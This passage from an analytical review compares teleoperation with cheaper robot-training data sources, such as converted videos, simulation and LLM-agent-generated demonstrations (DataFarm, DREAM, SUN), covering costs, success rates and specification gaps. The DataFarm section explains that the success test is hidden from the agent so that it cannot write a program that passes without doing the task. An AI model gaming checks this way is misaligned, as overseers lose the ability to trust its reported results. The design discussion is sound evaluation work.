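A fairer test used the first robot and only the four shared tasks. With 50 episodes per task, the success rate was 35.7% with converted videos and 47.3% with teleoperation. With 100 videos per task, the rate for converted videos rose to 51.8%. A filmed episode was therefore less useful for training than a teleoperated one, but one person-hour yields 5.6 times as many filmed episodes (214 versus 38). A factor of about two in this ratio comes from the second person that Lee and colleagues' teleoperation sessions needed.

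The 100 videos per task took 1.87 person-hours, and the 50 teleoperated episodes took 5.26. At $20 an hour, filming saves about $68 in labour. But converting the videos takes computing time. Lee and colleagues' figures for each stage add up to 695 seconds on one graphics processor for a 15-second video. At that rate, the 400 videos would take about 65 hours. This would cost about $195 at $3 an hour, the price another of these studies gives for a newer processor. The method therefore saves people's time but not necessarily money. Filming also leaves the robot free for other work, a benefit these sums don't include.

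The engineers could also choose the robot's pace. The filmed people moved about 1.25 times as fast as the teleoperated robot. When Lee and colleagues slowed the generated videos to the operators' speed, success on the four tasks rose from 75.9% to 85.7%. At twice the operators' speed, it fell to 57.1%.

### Films for seeing, simulation for acting

In *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026) pretrain one policy on films of people and simulated robot episodes, without converting the human movements into robot movements. Each source has its own input and output modules. Before the final training on a real robot, they keep the modules for real camera images and simulated robot actions, and discard those for simulated images and human movements. The policy thus learns from the films what real scenes look like,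 and from the simulator how its own arms move.

For each of four two-armed tasks, the training data consisted of 500 films, 500 simulated episodes and 80 real ones. In scenes unlike any in the films or the real recordings, a policy trained on all of it succeeded in 62.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% for a policy trained on the 80 real episodes alone.

This comparison favors the method. Fang and colleagues collected both kinds of extra data five times as fast as real-robot episodes, so the 1,000 extra episodes took about as long as 200 real ones. The better policy therefore had about 280 episodes' worth of collection time, compared with 80 for the other. In a second experiment with equal collection time, they spent half of the robot time filming people instead and generated the simulated data in parallel. The combination beat the best policy pretrained on only one of the two sources by 35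 percentage points.

### Two thousand episodes from one video

Strong and colleagues need even less from people. Their system starts with one ordinary video of a person doing a task, a phone scan of the objects, and photographs of similar objects. In their main task, the person puts a mug on a coffee machine.

Software tracks the position and orientation of the mug and the machine through the video. It places the robot's gripper midway between the person's thumb and index fingertip, and calculates the joint angles that would put it there. It then replaces the two objects with other models, matching the important parts, such as the handle and the drip tray. Each new episode begins with the objects in different places, and the software adjusts the demonstrated path to connect the new start to the new goal. The simulator produced 2,000 episodes in about two hours, after 25 minutes of automatic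 preparation.

For comparison, Strong and colleagues recorded 150 teleoperated demonstrations, which took two hours of operator time, compared with about one minute for the generated data. In 50 trials of the coffee-machine task on one robot, the policy trained on generated data succeeded 45 times and the one trained on teleoperation succeeded 31 times. However, the generated data covered 16 mugs and 9 machines, while the operators used only four of each.

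The variety of objects mattered more than the source of the data. When the generated episodes contained only the original mug and machine, the success rate was 36–38%. Teleoperated data with a single mug and machine did worse, at 10–12%. The best comparison of the sources is a task of setting a drill upright, because both datasets contained the same four drills. The generated data again did at least as well as the teleoperated data.

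Each generated episode was much less useful than a teleoperated one. On the coffee machine, it took 1,320 generated episodes to match 150 teleoperated demonstrations, or about nine episodes per demonstration.

### Demonstrations from a planner

*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) uses no human demonstrations. A user films the workspace for a minute and writes an instruction such as "put the blue block into the red bowl". Software reconstructs the scene in 3D, and a language model translates the instruction into a formal goal. A planner works out the steps and the arm movements, and produces 50 successful episodes. The system then makes more episodes by cutting these into segments, adapting the segments to new object positions and rejoining them. Finally, it renders each episode as the robot's cameras would see it.

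Each policy had 15 trials on the real robot:

| Task | Pretrained model | 100 teleoperated demonstrations | 1,000 generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block into bowl | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13 (86.7%) | 14 (93.3%) |
| Block into bowl | SmolVLA | 11 (73.3%) | 12 (80.0%) |
| Two fruits onto a plate | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 12 (80.0%) | 13 (86.7%) |
| Two fruits onto a plate | SmolVLA | 4 (26.7%) | 1 (6.7%) |

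Each of the three wins was by one trial. The results suggest the two sources were about equally useful at these sizes, except for SmolVLA on the longer task, where generating more than 500 demonstrations didn't help.

Sato and colleagues calculate that generating demonstrations takes less time than teleoperation beyond 73 demonstrations for the block task and 168 for the fruit task. The system takes 36 minutes on the block task and 95 on the fruit task before it produces its first demonstration, then a few seconds per demonstration. The fruit task takes longer to start because its episodes are 2.7 times as long and the planner fails on 38% of them.

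These break-even points assume that one generated demonstration replaces one teleoperated one. If it takes $k$ generated demonstrations to replace one, generation becomes quicker only when a team would otherwise have to teleoperate more than

$$N = \frac{F}{t - kg}$$

demonstrations. $F$ is the time spent before the first demonstration, $t$ is the time to teleoperate one, and $g$ is the time to generate one. With $k = 1$, the figures for the block imply that $t - g$ is about 30 seconds. If $g$ is 3 seconds and $k$ is 9, as on Strong and colleagues' coffee machine, $N$ rises from 73 to about 390. If $g$ is 2 seconds, it is about 160.

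The saving in human time, however, starts almost immediately, because the user scans once, calibrates once and gives one instruction whether the system generates 100 demonstrations or 1,000.

### DataFarm: a software agent in the operator's place

DataFarm, the system whose makers estimated the North American price of teleoperation, gives the largest role to software. Zhang, Ma and colleagues supply a written request and one calibration episode, a short recording of the robot in the real scene. The calibration episode shows the system the objects, the cameras and the robot, but none of its actions enter the training data. Coding agents based on large language models do the rest:

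1. An agent rebuilds the scene in a simulator. It labels each physical quantity as measured, fitted, assumed or unknown, and varies the uncertain ones.
2. One agent writes down the stages of the task and forbidden shortcuts, such as making an object jump to its destination. Another turns this into a success test, which the paper calls a judge, and freezes it.
3. A third agent writes an "expert", a program that controls the simulated robot. After each practice run, it learns the test's verdict, but it can't read the test.
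4. The system accepts the expert only if it also passes from starting positions that its author couldn't practise on.
5. The expert performs the task from many starting positions, and the simulator records the exact actions.
6. A video model makes the simulated episodes look real.
7. Automatic checks and a separate reviewing agent compare each video with the simulation and reject those that don't match.

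The hidden test is there because an agent that wrote both the program and its test might approve its own mistakes. An agent that could read the test might also write a program that passed the test without doing the task.

The video model has to change how an episode looks without changing what happens in it. DataFarm gives it the outlines of the robot and objects from the simulation, along with real photographs for colour and texture. The model generates the views from the head camera and both wrist cameras as a single video. When the researchers generated each view separately, extra cups appeared in the wrist views.

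Adapting the system to a new task costs about $26 on average, and each episode then costs $0.80. That comes to $107 for an hour of data, slightly less than the Chinese quote for teleoperation. That total assumes the video model runs on rented processors. Rendering a single episode with a commercial alternative would cost between $12 and $63 at its published price.

### Why DataFarm's policies did better

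Zhang, Ma and colleagues also trained policies on 100 generated episodes per task and gave them the same trials as the policies trained on teleoperation. The altered scene is the one with the unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light:

| Source of training data | Successes in original scene | Successes in altered scene |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 84 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| DataFarm | 93 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
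| DataFarm's motions with ordinary simulator graphics | 26 of 100 | 21 of 100 |

The gap of nine successes in the original scene could be due to chance. The gap of 41 in the altered scene is far too large for that, but it doesn't show that DataFarm's actions were better than the operators'. The operators had recorded everything in one scene, while DataFarm's training videos showed several tabletops, such as wood and stone, under warmer and cooler light. A policy trained on varied scenes should perform better with an unfamiliar tablecloth, regardless of where the actions came from.

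The researchers could have isolated the effect of the actions' source by using the video model to give the teleoperated episodes the same variety of tables and lighting. Operators could also have recorded on several surfaces, at extra cost. The original-scene comparison has a milder version of the same problem, because DataFarm's training data were more varied there too.

The last row of the table isolates the effect of realistic images. Those policies learned from the same motions as DataFarm's, but their training images were ordinary simulator graphics with random textures and lighting. So the realistic images account for most of the difference between 26 successes and 93. The row doesn't isolate the effect of using the agent's motions instead of a person's.

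### The success test as the specification

An operator carries coffee around a laptop without being told to, but a program that generates demonstrations won't avoid the laptop by default. Suppose its success test only requires the cup to end upright at the back of the table, and the shortest route there passes over the laptop. That route satisfies the test and may appear in all 1,000 of the program's demonstrations, in which case a policy trained on them would learn to carry coffee over laptops.

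The problem with teleoperation was that the recordings fitted several rules, at least one of which protected the laptop. Here, the test is incomplete, and nothing in the data suggests that anyone cares about what it leaves out. Outcome labels on real attempts have the same limitation, but the robots making those attempts had started from operators' demonstrations, which reflected some unwritten preferences.

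Published success tests can leave out part of what a task requires. One of DataFarm's tasks is to beat a drum in rhythm, but a real-robot trial succeeds if the robot strikes the drum at least twice. Lee and colleagues count pouring as a success when the robot tilts the bottle over the cup. These conditions are reasonable for a research trial, but a system that used them to select training data would not select for a steady beat or a full cup.

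Zhang, Ma and colleagues found a more serious gap in the review process when they compared language models. One model's drumming program produced five episodes that passed review, but four of them exceeded the robot's joint speed limit, which the review hadn't tested. A reviewer did notice the same fault in another model's episodes and rejected them. An operator is much less likely to make this mistake, because a real arm can't follow commands that exceed its limits.

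In Sato and colleagues' system, the language model can choose only from conditions that people have already programmed, such as one object resting on another. They argue that a mistake in the specification will therefore lead to missing demonstrations, not wrong ones. This holds for nonsensical goals, which the software rejects, but a goal that is sensible yet incomplete would still produce plenty of demonstrations. Their planner also accounts only for the robot, the listed objects and the surface they stand on, so it could send the arm through an unlisted laptop even though the laptop appears in the pictures.

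In *SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a program that defines each stage of a task and when it is complete, and a separate test checks the final result. If the program marks a drawer as open but the separate test fails, the system reports a "false completion" and the agent has to repair the program. The paper reports that controllers trained this way generated demonstrations 10.57 times as fast as human teleoperation. Comparing the program with the test can expose a badly written condition, but both come from the same instruction, so a requirement missing from the instruction will probably be missing from both.

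A written test also has advantages over an operator's habits. People can read it before training starts. If they notice that it doesn't mention the laptop, they can add a line and regenerate all the data, whereas an operator would have to record new scenes. People can also keep the attempts that fail the test. About two-thirds of Sato and colleagues' multiplied attempts failed the checks, and DataFarm stores every failed attempt. These attempts could serve as negative demonstrations without anyone having to clean up spilled coffee, although neither study trained policies on them.

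Films of people fall in between, because a filmed person will also avoid the laptop. But Strong and colleagues' method might lose this information, because it tracks the mug and the coffee machine and adjusts the path to their new positions, regardless of where the laptop is.

### Contact, force and executable actions

The best argument for paying an operator is that teleoperation records a real robot's actions as it touches real objects. In demonstrations from cheaper sources, at least part of this information is estimated.

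Lee and colleagues acknowledge that actions inferred from video can't capture forces and aren't yet precise enough for tight insertions. A video looks much the same however hard the fingers press, whereas ALOHA's recordings captured how hard the operator was pushing. DataFarm has to assume an object's weight and friction if the calibration episode doesn't reveal them, and its developers acknowledge that varying the assumed values may not be enough for some tasks.

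One result complicates this argument. In the simulator that Strong and colleagues mainly used, a grasped object moves with the gripper, and the fingers exert no force on it. When they generated the same number of episodes in a simulator that models contact but looks less realistic, successes on the coffee-machine task fell from 45 to 31 out of 50 trials. Realistic images apparently mattered more than realistic contact for putting a mug on a tray. The same probably isn't true of plugging in a cable or turning a pen within the hand, but none of these comparisons included such a task.

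### Who ran the comparisons

In all these studies, the researchers tested their own substitute against teleoperation they had arranged themselves. That doesn't make the results wrong, but they could have handicapped teleoperation by accident in many ways. For example, Sato and colleagues' operator used a small leader arm from a different robot, with software translating its hand movements. The papers also don't compare operators of different skill, although Guo and colleagues found that one operator's demonstrations can be worth much more than another's.

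The tasks were also short. Lee and colleagues and the DataFarm team recorded teleoperated episodes for comparison, and these averaged less than half a minute. Small errors have little time to compound in such tasks, and a written success test can be simple. Sato and colleagues' results for two fruits give some reason to expect more trouble with longer tasks.

The substitutes haven't eliminated teleoperation. Lee and colleagues still need some teleoperation for each new robot, and Fang and colleagues finish with 80 real episodes per task. Four of the studies start from $\pi_{0.5}$, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues cite as one of the models that large teleoperated datasets made possible. In those four, the substitutes replaced the last 50 to 150 demonstrations of each task, and the policies kept whatever they had learned from earlier teleoperation.
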